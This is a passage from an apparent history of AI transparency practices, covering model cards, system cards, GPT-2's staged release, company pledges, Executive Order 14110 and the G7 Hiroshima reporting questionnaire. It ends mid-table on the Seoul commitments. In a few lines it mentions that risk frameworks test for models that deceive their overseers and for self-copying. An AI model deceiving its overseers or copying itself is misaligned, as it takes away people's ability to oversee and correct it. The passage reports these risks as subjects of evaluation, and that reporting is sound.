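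Splitting the results by one characteristic at a time doesn't fully reveal the problem either. The error rate is 12% for women and 19.5% for darker-skinned people, but 33% for darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted results for combinations of characteristics, with a margin of error. With only 100 photographs of darker-skinned women, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 42%.

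A model card can show a failure only if the company tested the affected groups. CelebA has no labels for skin type, so the smile detector's card could not have revealed the failure that Buolamwini found. Mitchell and colleagues noted this gap under the card's caveats, but a less careful developer could omit it or choose an easy test. Mitchell's team acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on whoever writes it, doubted that standards would soon prevent misleading cards, and recommended outside audits as well.

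*Model Cards for Model Reporting* suggested that people affected by a model's decisions could use its card to seek remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than they suit those people.

### IBM's FactSheets

Two months before the model card paper appeared, researchers at IBM proposed documenting the whole service that a customer buys. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a speech translation service, which may chain together one model that recognizes words, another that translates them and a third that speaks the result. A system can be unsafe even when each of its components is safe, so a separate card for each model might not reveal the problem.

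Arnold and colleagues modelled the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. A FactSheet covers the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage, meaning the history of its data and versions. Suppliers would issue a new FactSheet whenever they changed the service and could never delete old results. Customers could therefore see whether a service had got worse, which they can't learn from a card written once at launch. Because suppliers that pick their own tests can pick flattering ones, Arnold and colleagues wanted standard tests, but few existed.

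The IBM researchers expected FactSheets to be voluntary at first. Peer pressure might then make them a de facto requirement, like Energy Star labels on appliances, and independent certification might follow for the riskiest uses. This resembles what Finnemore and Sikkink call a norm cascade, except that the IBM researchers relied more on customers' demands than on any sense of duty among suppliers.

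### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full model, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It instead published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, and called this limited release "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

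Here "disclosure" meant releasing the model itself. OpenAI evidently thought other researchers would expect it to publish its work and that it owed them a reason for withholding GPT-2. The digital rights group EFF wrote that month that, whether or not the decision was right, OpenAI could have handled it much better, and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up.

In May OpenAI settled on what it called a staged release. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI released a version with 355 million that month, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November. OpenAI's report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), explained that the delays gave the company time to look for misuse and everyone else time to prepare.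 Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the model. Researchers at Cornell, for example, examined how easily machine-written disinformation fools people.

OpenAI's staff watched online forums and found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but almost no sign of anyone doing it. They acknowledged that they could not observe governments or skilled criminals. The finding is also hard to interpret because GPT-2 may have been less dangerous than OpenAI feared. Students at Brown University had in any case published a similar model, partly to show that they could build one.

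Some other developers showed similar caution. The AI company Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model with its chatbot demonstration, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Solaiman and colleagues report that the makers of GROVER, a similar model, released it in steps, and that Salesforce published an analysis of societal effects along with its language model. OpenAI had an interest in finding others who followed its example, but these are specific cases, and they look like the emergence stage of a norm, though one about careful release more than documentation.

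*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release while others had disputed it. Stability AI tried staged release in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but someone leaked the model 12 days after the first stage. OpenAI had predicted in its GPT-2 announcement that safety concerns would reduce what it published in future, and its 2023 report on GPT-4 fit that prediction.

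### From the model to the product

OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2 in November 2019, within about a year of the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues on which it was modeled. The format came mostly from Google, a competitor, and nobody had required OpenAI to use it. The public code repository for OpenAI's next language model, *GPT-3* (2020), had no card on 3 June, six days after the first files went up, but OpenAI later added one. That September it published another *Model Card* (2020), for a model that summarizes text, and again credited Mitchell and colleagues.

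Model cards did not fit general language models such as GPT-2 well. A smile detector does one task, so its developer can list the intended uses and measure the errors, whereas people can use a general language model for nearly anything. Model cards were also written for readers who wanted to use a model properly, while OpenAI worried that people would misuse GPT-2. Finally, Mitchell and colleagues meant a card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the likely benefits of release outweighed the risks, but outsiders wanted to examine that judgment itself in the case of GPT-2.

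In April 2022 OpenAI began previewing DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, to a limited number of trusted users. It released a document on the preview's "Risks and Limitations" in a file named "system-card". This was the first OpenAI document with that name. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to it and credits model cards and system cards as inspiration.

The DALL·E 2 document described possible harms and what OpenAI was doing about them. In passages reproduced in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI warned that, without guardrails, people could use such models to make deceptive images, which could weaken trust in genuine ones. OpenAI also worried that a harmless preview might lead others to invest more in the technology, according to a 2022 article in the AI Incident Database. None of the nine sections of a model card has an obvious place for that concern, which is not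 about the model's accuracy.

A later change to DALL·E 2 shows why the whole product needed describing. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique, applied "at the system level", for producing more diverse pictures of people when a user typed a word like "firefighter" without specifying race or gender. Researchers who experimented with the product noticed that it seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to users' requests. Tests of the model alone would have missed this, along with the filters and human monitoring that OpenAI had put around the model.

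A system card can cover threats and safeguards that a model card leaves out. But the developer still writes it, and its looser format, with no fixed list of tests, makes it harder to compare two products or notice that a developer has skipped something.

### What developers wrote, and what they left blank

Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload a model, made the README file in each model's folder the standard place for a model card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site as of October 2022 and found that only 32,111 (43%) had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, however, so most of the undocumented models were rarely downloaded.

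The cards themselves were often thin. The average one had 191 words.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained a model and left out how well it worked and where it failed. When they reported test results, they tended to give a single figure for the whole test set, a habit model cards were supposed to end. Software that fills in a template produced about 85% of the few environmental sections, the sort of automation Gebru and colleagues had opposed for datasheets. The researchers found sections by searching for keywords, so they may have missed some, but probably not enough to change these findings.

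Liang and colleagues also tested whether model cards benefit developers by increasing downloads. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, spent about 40 minutes per model writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They then compared the change in weekly downloads over three weeks with the change for 92 similar models that they left alone. Downloads rose by 2.2% in the first batch of 26 models, about the same as in the comparison group. In the second batch of 16, they rose by 29%, while the comparison group showed no significant change.

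The researchers suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday might have masked an effect in the first batch. That explanation is not very convincing, because the three weeks after each upload included the holiday. With so few models, a handful could have produced the rise in the second batch. The experiment is weak evidence that a good card attracts users.

Cards had become more common by 2025, but not more uniform. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in documents for five leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and in 100 Hugging Face cards. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A person can usually work out that two headings mean the same thing, but doing this across hundreds of models is slow. Sponsors of clinical trials avoid the problem by reporting in standard tables.

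More than 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's design and test results, and about 65% addressed safety, often superficially. These figures are much higher than those of Liang and colleagues, but they don't show that practice improved, because the sample is small and the two teams counted differently.

Mamirov and colleagues then had three language models search public documents on 50 AI models and vote on how fully the documents covered each topic, all for less than $3. Most developers scored below 60%, and the largest gaps were in deceptive behavior, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and child safety. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%. xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report as recently as that July, but the scoring measured coverage and did not penalize late reports.

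## 2023: a closed technical report, company pledges and a federal reporting duty

OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying customers in March 2023 and published a 98-page paper about it, but would not disclose the model's size or explain how it had built it. Four years earlier, the company had stated how many parameters GPT-2 had but held back the full model for months.

### What OpenAI withheld and what it published

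OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public data and data licensed from other companies. The report gave no further details about the architecture, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI said it planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

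OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of its computing power. A chart in the GPT-4 technical report compares the models, but it gives their computing power only as fractions of GPT-4's, so readers can't learn the actual amount. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense*, a 2023 paper, tried to work backwards from the chart and arrived at about 17 trillion parameters, which would have required some 28 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. That is twenty times the largest dataset anyone had reported, so the estimate mainly shows how little information outsiders had.

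OpenAI was more open about risk. It attached a system card on dangers such as bias, disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity, and people relying too heavily on the model. The card also describes OpenAI's safeguards and how experts in various fields tried to make the model misbehave. OpenAI had written a similar document for the limited preview of DALL·E 2, but GPT-4 was a general-purpose model already on sale.

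The missing technical facts make some of the published results harder to check. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. A model can do well on an exam because it saw the questions during training, and OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam questions. OpenAI therefore reran each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores, but outsiders could not repeat this check without the training data.

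### The argument over secrecy

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the secrecy was mainly meant to keep competitors from quickly copying the company's work (Kahn, 2023, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*). He expected safety, the other reason given in the technical report, to become important later, when models were capable enough to do serious harm.

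He also rejected OpenAI's earlier openness. "Flat out, we were wrong," he told The Verge, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). He argued that sharing research openly made no sense if AI was going to become extremely powerful.

Ben Schmidt, an executive at Nomic AI, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about what was in its training set. Other critics said the secrecy made OpenAI's work harder to replicate, and some thought it would also hinder researchers developing safeguards, according to the summary of The Verge's article in Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*.

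A detailed training recipe could help a careless or malicious developer as well as a competitor. But the safety argument doesn't cover everything OpenAI withheld. Kahn lists the model's carbon footprint among the secrets, and it is hard to see how anyone could misuse that figure, except perhaps to estimate the computing power. A company could use the competition argument to justify withholding almost anything a rival might find useful.

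### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The administration wrote in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) that AI companies had "a profound obligation to behave responsibly".

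In the sixth of the eight commitments, companies promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The reports would include "discussion of societal risks, such as effects on fairness and bias". They would also cover safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities where a company could responsibly publish them, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail.

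In July the White House limited the commitments to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among its examples. As the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out, a company could therefore release a new model as capable as GPT-4 without having to produce the promised report. It is also unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each later release. If it meant the date of each release, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to produce a report.

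The September version instead covered models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Companies behind the leader would therefore also have to issue a report whenever they surpassed their own best model. The September version still left out smaller or cheaper models, even widely used ones.

### How the companies scored

The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had kept them, using 30 indicators drawn from the text, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies 1 or 0 on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest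 in discussion with their co-authors.

Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI did best, at 83%, and Apple worst, at 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the learned numbers that someone could steal to run a model without permission. Wang and colleagues give the average there as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which they list among the companies that scored zero but give 100% in their table. Companies also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%) and on adversarial testing (35%).

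The average for public reporting was higher, at 64%, but it varied greatly with the kind of fact.

| What the pledge asked companies to report | Companies that published it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Societal risks | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Every company described what its model could do, but only Anthropic and OpenAI published both safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Amazon explained how it had done its adversarial testing but left out the results.

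A low score in another area, such as security, does not prove that a company broke its word, because companies had promised public reports only under the sixth commitment, and describing defenses in detail might help a thief. Even the disclosure scores do not show what the pledge achieved, because Wang and colleagues had no matching scores from before July 2023. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but the researchers suspected that the July companies' practices were already closer to the commitments before they signed.

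### A duty to report to the government

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an order that would make some disclosure compulsory. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful "dual-use" models. These are general models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping people without expertise make biological weapons.

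A president needs statutory authority to impose such a duty on private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defense. His administration thus treated information about AI models as a national security matter.

The order required companies to report:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
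- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were keeping them secure;
- the results of adversarial tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies had to report any test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, a model's ability to copy itself, and its use to influence real or virtual events. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

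The Commerce Department could set its own technical thresholds. In the meantime, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size would need about 12 days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice because clusters seldom run at full speed.

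Whether a company had to report depended on computing power, one of the facts OpenAI had refused to publish for GPT-4. The order also covered planned training, so the government could learn about a model long before any system card appeared.

The order's reporting section required companies to report to the government, but it did not require the Commerce Department to publish the reports or name the companies that filed them, so the public would not necessarily learn anything. It also did not create a public registry like ClinicalTrials.gov, where anyone can see which results are overdue. No public list therefore shows how many companies complied or what they disclosed, but that does not mean they filed nothing.

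President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. In 2026, Executive Order 14409 took a voluntary approach to national security oversight of advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Trump did not undo the companies' 2023 commitments, which were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues.

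### The policies published before Bletchley

In September 2023, ahead of the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in early November, technology secretary Michelle Donelan asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's collection of these policies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), also includes one from Inflection.

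The government had asked about nine areas, including security, testing, misuse and controls on training data. Another was "responsible capability scaling", the government's term for what a safety framework sets out. On the same day, it published its own list of recommended practices, which companies did not have to follow.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues quickly compared the six companies' policies with the 42 practices on that list. They gave two points for each practice a company clearly met, one for a possible match and none for a failure. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

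Only Anthropic had published a policy on capability scaling. Google DeepMind was preparing one, and Microsoft referred to a policy that OpenAI had not finished. OpenAI published that policy, its Preparedness Framework, in December, according to *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (OpenAI, 2025). None of the six companies met the recommendation to let outsiders assess the data that went into their models.

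The scores are rough, since the companies may not have seen the detailed list when they wrote their answers, and Anthropic seems to have lost points by misreading a question about training data as one about users' data. Readers also had to take on trust most of what the documents said about the companies' practices and plans. Still, the British government got six major developers to answer the same questions in public within about two months, without a law. The companies had also made public promises to the White House that summer, and OpenAI presented its answer partly as a progress report on them, according to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*.

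### The five tests at the end of 2023

By December, fifteen companies, including most of the best-known American developers, had promised to report on their models. The promise covered only future models above a high threshold, so few companies had yet had to keep it. The G7 governments had also agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers.

Late disclosure was not yet a serious problem. OpenAI published its system card with GPT-4, and the six companies answered Donelan before the summit. Their answers were incomplete, however, because five of the six had no finished policy on dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind and Microsoft wrote that such policies were coming, which suggests that they considered the question fair.

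Sutskever answered OpenAI's critics by saying that the company's earlier openness had been wrong. He thereby rejected the old expectation that AI researchers publish how they build their models, rather than claiming an exception to it. The White House did little to defend that expectation. Its public reporting commitment covered capabilities, limitations, uses and risks, but not a model's size, computing power or training data. The British government did ask about training data, but the answers it received were weak.

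Companies had also faced few consequences for withholding information. Schmidt and others mocked OpenAI's name, but no law or pledge in March 2023 allowed anyone to penalize the company for what it withheld. The White House commitments carried no penalties, and a low score from researchers could at most embarrass a company.

OpenAI accepted some disadvantage by publishing a good deal about GPT-4's risks, including some that reflected badly on its product, but it withheld information that would have helped its competitors. By the end of 2023, an expectation was emerging that leading developers would report on their models' risks, while the older expectation that they would explain how they had built those models had weakened.

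## 2023 to 2026: public reporting under the G7 Hiroshima code

In October 2023, the G7 governments asked AI developers everywhere to report to the public, through the voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. President Biden ordered American developers to report to their government the same month. The code is named after the Japanese city that hosted that year's G7 summit.

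### The eleven actions

The code calls on developers to do eleven things:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's development and use.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment.
3. Report publicly on capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society.
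5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks.
6. Invest in security, including protection for model weights.
7. Help users recognize AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.
8. Fund and carry out research on reducing risks.
9. Develop AI for problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Manage data quality, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

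The third action repeats the White House pledge of July 2023 almost word for word, but the G7 asked for a transparency report on "all new significant releases", not only on models beyond the current frontier. Each report should describe the developer's safety evaluations, the system's limitations, its risks to society and the results of adversarial testing, and developers should keep it up to date. The code doesn't define "significant", so a developer could argue that a particular release didn't need a report.

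The G7 governments also promised to develop ways to monitor whether developers followed the code. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), they asked for help in March 2024 from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies that collects data and sets policy standards.

### From a code to a questionnaire

The OECD tested a questionnaire in the summer of 2024 and launched it on 7 February 2025, just before the AI summit in Paris. The questions covered seven themes: identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labeling AI content, research, and benefits to society. Most questions asked for free-text answers. The OECD publishes the answers in full on its website.

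The questionnaire covers an organization's general practices once a year, whereas the code's third action calls for a report on each significant release. A company can therefore fill in the questionnaire properly while one of its models has no documentation. Google's report appeared on 18 April 2025, nine days after Fortune reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card. Google described its risk categories, testing teams and safety framework in detail, but readers can't tell from a description of a company's usual practices whether it followed them for its newest model.

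According to the frequently asked questions in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that a reporting organization comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They don't assess whether the answers are true; the organization itself attests to that. The OECD can remove from a list of participants any organization that gives false information, acts contrary to its report or goes more than a year without filing a new one.

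Anyone can check the last of these from the dates on the published reports, just as anyone can check whether clinical trial results are overdue. The false-information ground is harder to apply because someone outside the OECD would first have to discover that the information was false.

### The first round

Twenty-five organizations reported in 2025, according to the OECD's public register. Nine were Japanese and seven American. Among the American organizations, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft reported in April, and Amazon reported at the end of October. Meta and xAI did not report. Neither did any organization from Britain, France or Italy, although all three belong to the G7.

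The reports varied greatly in length. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an assessment from the Brookings Institution, list 23 pages for Amazon, 18 for the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi and 10 for ABEJA, a smaller Japanese company. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analyzed the first 20 reports. Five more appeared after the analysis, bringing the total given on later OECD web pages to 25. The OECD found that many organizations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help explain a model's behavior. The organizations identified risks in very different ways. An OECD official later told an audience in Paris that they also differed significantly in how mature their practices were.

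In a summary of the findings, the OECD saw signs of a "cultural shift towards voluntary transparency". Answers from twenty volunteers are weak evidence for that, because organizations with good practices are more likely to volunteer, nobody verified the answers, and there was no earlier round to compare them with. Several of the best-known participants had also already promised the White House that they would publish much of the same information.

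*Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, notes that some participants described internal benefits such as better coordination. A questionnaire that makes a company's legal, security and research departments share information may well be useful, even if few outsiders read the answers.

### Two answers to the same question

The first question is how an organization defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". The OECD published Anthropic's and OpenAI's answers on 15 April 2025.

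Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in one sentence that refers readers to the Transparency Hub, a section of the company's website. Nearly all of Anthropic's other answers do the same.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes in detail how the company assesses and manages risk. OpenAI scores its models on several kinds of dangerous capability. A model that scores "High" must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that scores "Critical" must have them before OpenAI develops it any further. OpenAI also sorts risks by likelihood and impact into those it can accept, those it must reduce and those that require it to redesign or drop something. The report lists eight areas of concern, including cyberattacks, privacy and bias.

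This answer shows that OpenAI has a rule connecting test results to decisions, but not what a model must be able to do to count as "High", which models had reached that level, or who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI is more concrete under another question, where it reports that more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before its launch. There it describes the size of the effort but refers readers to the system card for the findings.

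Anthropic's hub linked to a full system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent model, so the two answers do not show that Anthropic disclosed less. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic stated that it publishes a model card, a system card or an addendum with each release, which anyone can check against its release dates. But when a company answers by link, readers have to assemble the comparison themselves. And if Anthropic rewrites its website, the OECD's copy will no longer show what the company was telling people in April 2025.

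The companies' scales don't match either. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question with "Critical Capability Levels", some for misuse by people and some for models that might deceive their overseers. Readers can't tell from the reports whether a model at one of Google's levels is more or less dangerous than one that OpenAI would score "High".

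One early question was whether the organization uses incident reports to help identify risks. All three companies answered "yes". These answers are easy to compare, but readers learn almost nothing from them, since a company that reads one incident report a year could truthfully say the same.

### Version 2.0

On 28 May 2026, during France's presidency of the G7, the OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris. Several questions now combine checkboxes with space for an explanation, so that the OECD can count how many organizations follow a practice and readers can see how they do it. The questions differ for companies that build models, companies that build applications on top of them, and companies that only use AI. The OECD also simplified the form for small businesses and added questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Organizations can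 still report at any time of year.

The new format includes questions about agents. Of the 31 organizations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or use agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Twenty of those 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. An agent with access to a company's email can do harm that the same model could not do in a chat window, so assessing the model alone will miss much of the risk.

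Some of the other 18 organizations may assess whole systems but not have mentioned it. The count also gives a tiny company with a few research agents the same weight as OpenAI, and it doesn't show whether the developers of the most capable models are among the eight.

### Who pledged and who reported

At the launch, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organizations had pledged to report under the new version. Thirty-one reports followed. A comparison of the OECD's list of pledgers with its register suggests that about 21 of some 56 pledgers had reported by the end of November. The other ten reports came from organizations that were not on the list, including Anthropic. Four more reports arrived in November, all from non-pledgers.

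Pledgers that have not yet reported may still do so. The OECD first asked for submissions by 1 September 2026 for its next full analysis, but its *Inside AI risk management*, published in November 2026, gives a cutoff of 15 January 2027.

Of the 25 organizations in the register that reported in 2025, 16 kept to the annual schedule and reported again in 2026. By 30 November, the other nine had all gone more than a year without a new report, though the parent company of one, TELUS Digital, did report. The remaining eight include Amazon and SoftBank, which had both pledged to use the new version.

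| Developer | 2025 report | On the 2026 pledge list | 2026 report, as of 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes, in October | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Google's entries for 2026 are uncertain because the pledge list and the register each contain an entry without a name. The unnamed 2026 report is probably Google's, since the entry for its 2025 report also lacks a name. No Chinese developer appears in the register, but Chinese companies may not have been able to report, because the OECD accepts reports only from eligible countries.

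OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported twice without any legal duty, which is better evidence of a disclosure norm than a single report would be. Reporting takes them little effort, since they can describe their policies in general terms or link to pages they have already written. Meta and xAI did not take part and didn't have to give a reason.

### Overlap with the European rules

Companies that sell AI in the European Union must also comply with the EU's AI Act, and developers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice to help them do so. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organization, compared the new questionnaire with the Act and the code. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA found that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules cover. Of those questions, 58% (about 46% of the whole questionnaire)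 align strongly or partly with the rules, and the rest align weakly.

An OECD question can cover the same subject as an EU legal duty but call for a different answer. The OECD asks how an organization manages risk in general, which a few paragraphs can answer. The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to particular models and require more specific documentation, much of it for regulators. The OECD's questions also have to suit companies that only use AI, while the code of practice is for companies that build models. These differences probably account for much of the weak alignment. Some of the remaining 20% may come from subjects such as AI for climate and education, where the G7 wanted to encourage beneficial work and a regulator would have little to enforce.

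CeSIA's figures support the article's point that a company can reuse evidence it has prepared for the EU when it fills in the OECD's form. The OECD answers are much less useful for meeting EU requirements. The OECD warns participants that a report doesn't count as compliance with any other framework, and a company that answered every question on the form could still be far from meeting its European duties.

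### Common standard or diluted membership

Supporters hope that the questionnaire will give companies and governments a shared way to describe AI risks. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce executive Paula Goldman argued that countries are adopting different definitions of risk and transparency, which makes compliance harder for companies that operate in many of them. Another OECD article compares the framework to the voluntary bodies that coordinate the internet, whose standards gradually became common reference points. Salesforce took part in both rounds and helped with the new version, so Goldman isn't a neutral judge, but her complaint about conflicting rules is reasonable.

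There is also a good argument for including companies that use AI but don't develop it. Harm often depends on how a business deploys a model, and a hospital or transport company knows things about its own use that the model's developer doesn't.

The G7 wrote the code for organizations developing "the most advanced AI systems", but the organizations that reported in 2026 include a preparatory school in South Korea, the Paris transport operator RATP and several small consultancies. More reports therefore don't mean that the framework covers more of the most capable models. Cohere joined in 2026, but Amazon had not returned by the end of November.

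Much of the growth seems to reflect recruitment by the host country. No French organizations reported in 2025, but after the launch in Paris they made up nine of the 31 in the summer of 2026. Japan, which began the process, supplied the largest group in the first round. The French magazine Alliancy, in *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* (2026), called the first year's total modest and compared the framework to a language still looking for speakers. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the norm is still emerging, because governments have to persuade organizations to join.

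Reports from small firms don't make OpenAI's report any worse, and the separate questions for each role make it easier to exclude those firms when comparing developers. The main risk is that readers may see the number of reports rise and overlook which companies haven't submitted one. Reports from Meta and xAI, which are closer to what Finnemore and Sikkink call critical states, would strengthen this norm more than another fifty from companies that build no models of their own.

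## 2024 and 2025: the Seoul commitments and the late or missing safety reports

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The White House pledge and the G7 code had asked companies to report on their models but set no deadline. In Seoul, each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

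### What the companies promised

The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia joined later.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, commits each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and to explain how it will keep its models below them. A company that cannot keep a model below these thresholds commits not to develop or deploy it.

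Two of the eight paragraphs deal with transparency. In paragraph VII the companies promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the other commitments, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets, which Google and others could later invoke. In paragraph VIII they promised to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and other outsiders took part in assessing their models. They also affirmed a list of existing good practices, including public reporting on a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.

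The Seoul commitments applied only to frontier AI, which the signatories defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The text doesn't mention model cards or system cards, and it sets no deadline for reporting on a particular release. A company could also change its approach if it publicly explained why.

The companies welcomed the commitments in statements collected in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, described them as the result of "a multi-year effort to establish global norms". Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, thought they showed that the major AI companies "agree on basic safety standards". Such statements are easy to make at a summit, but after making them the companies could hardly claim that nobody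 expected anything of them.

### Who met the deadline

METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, keeps a running list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That list and the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* show what the original sixteen signatories had done.

| What the company published | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| A finished framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
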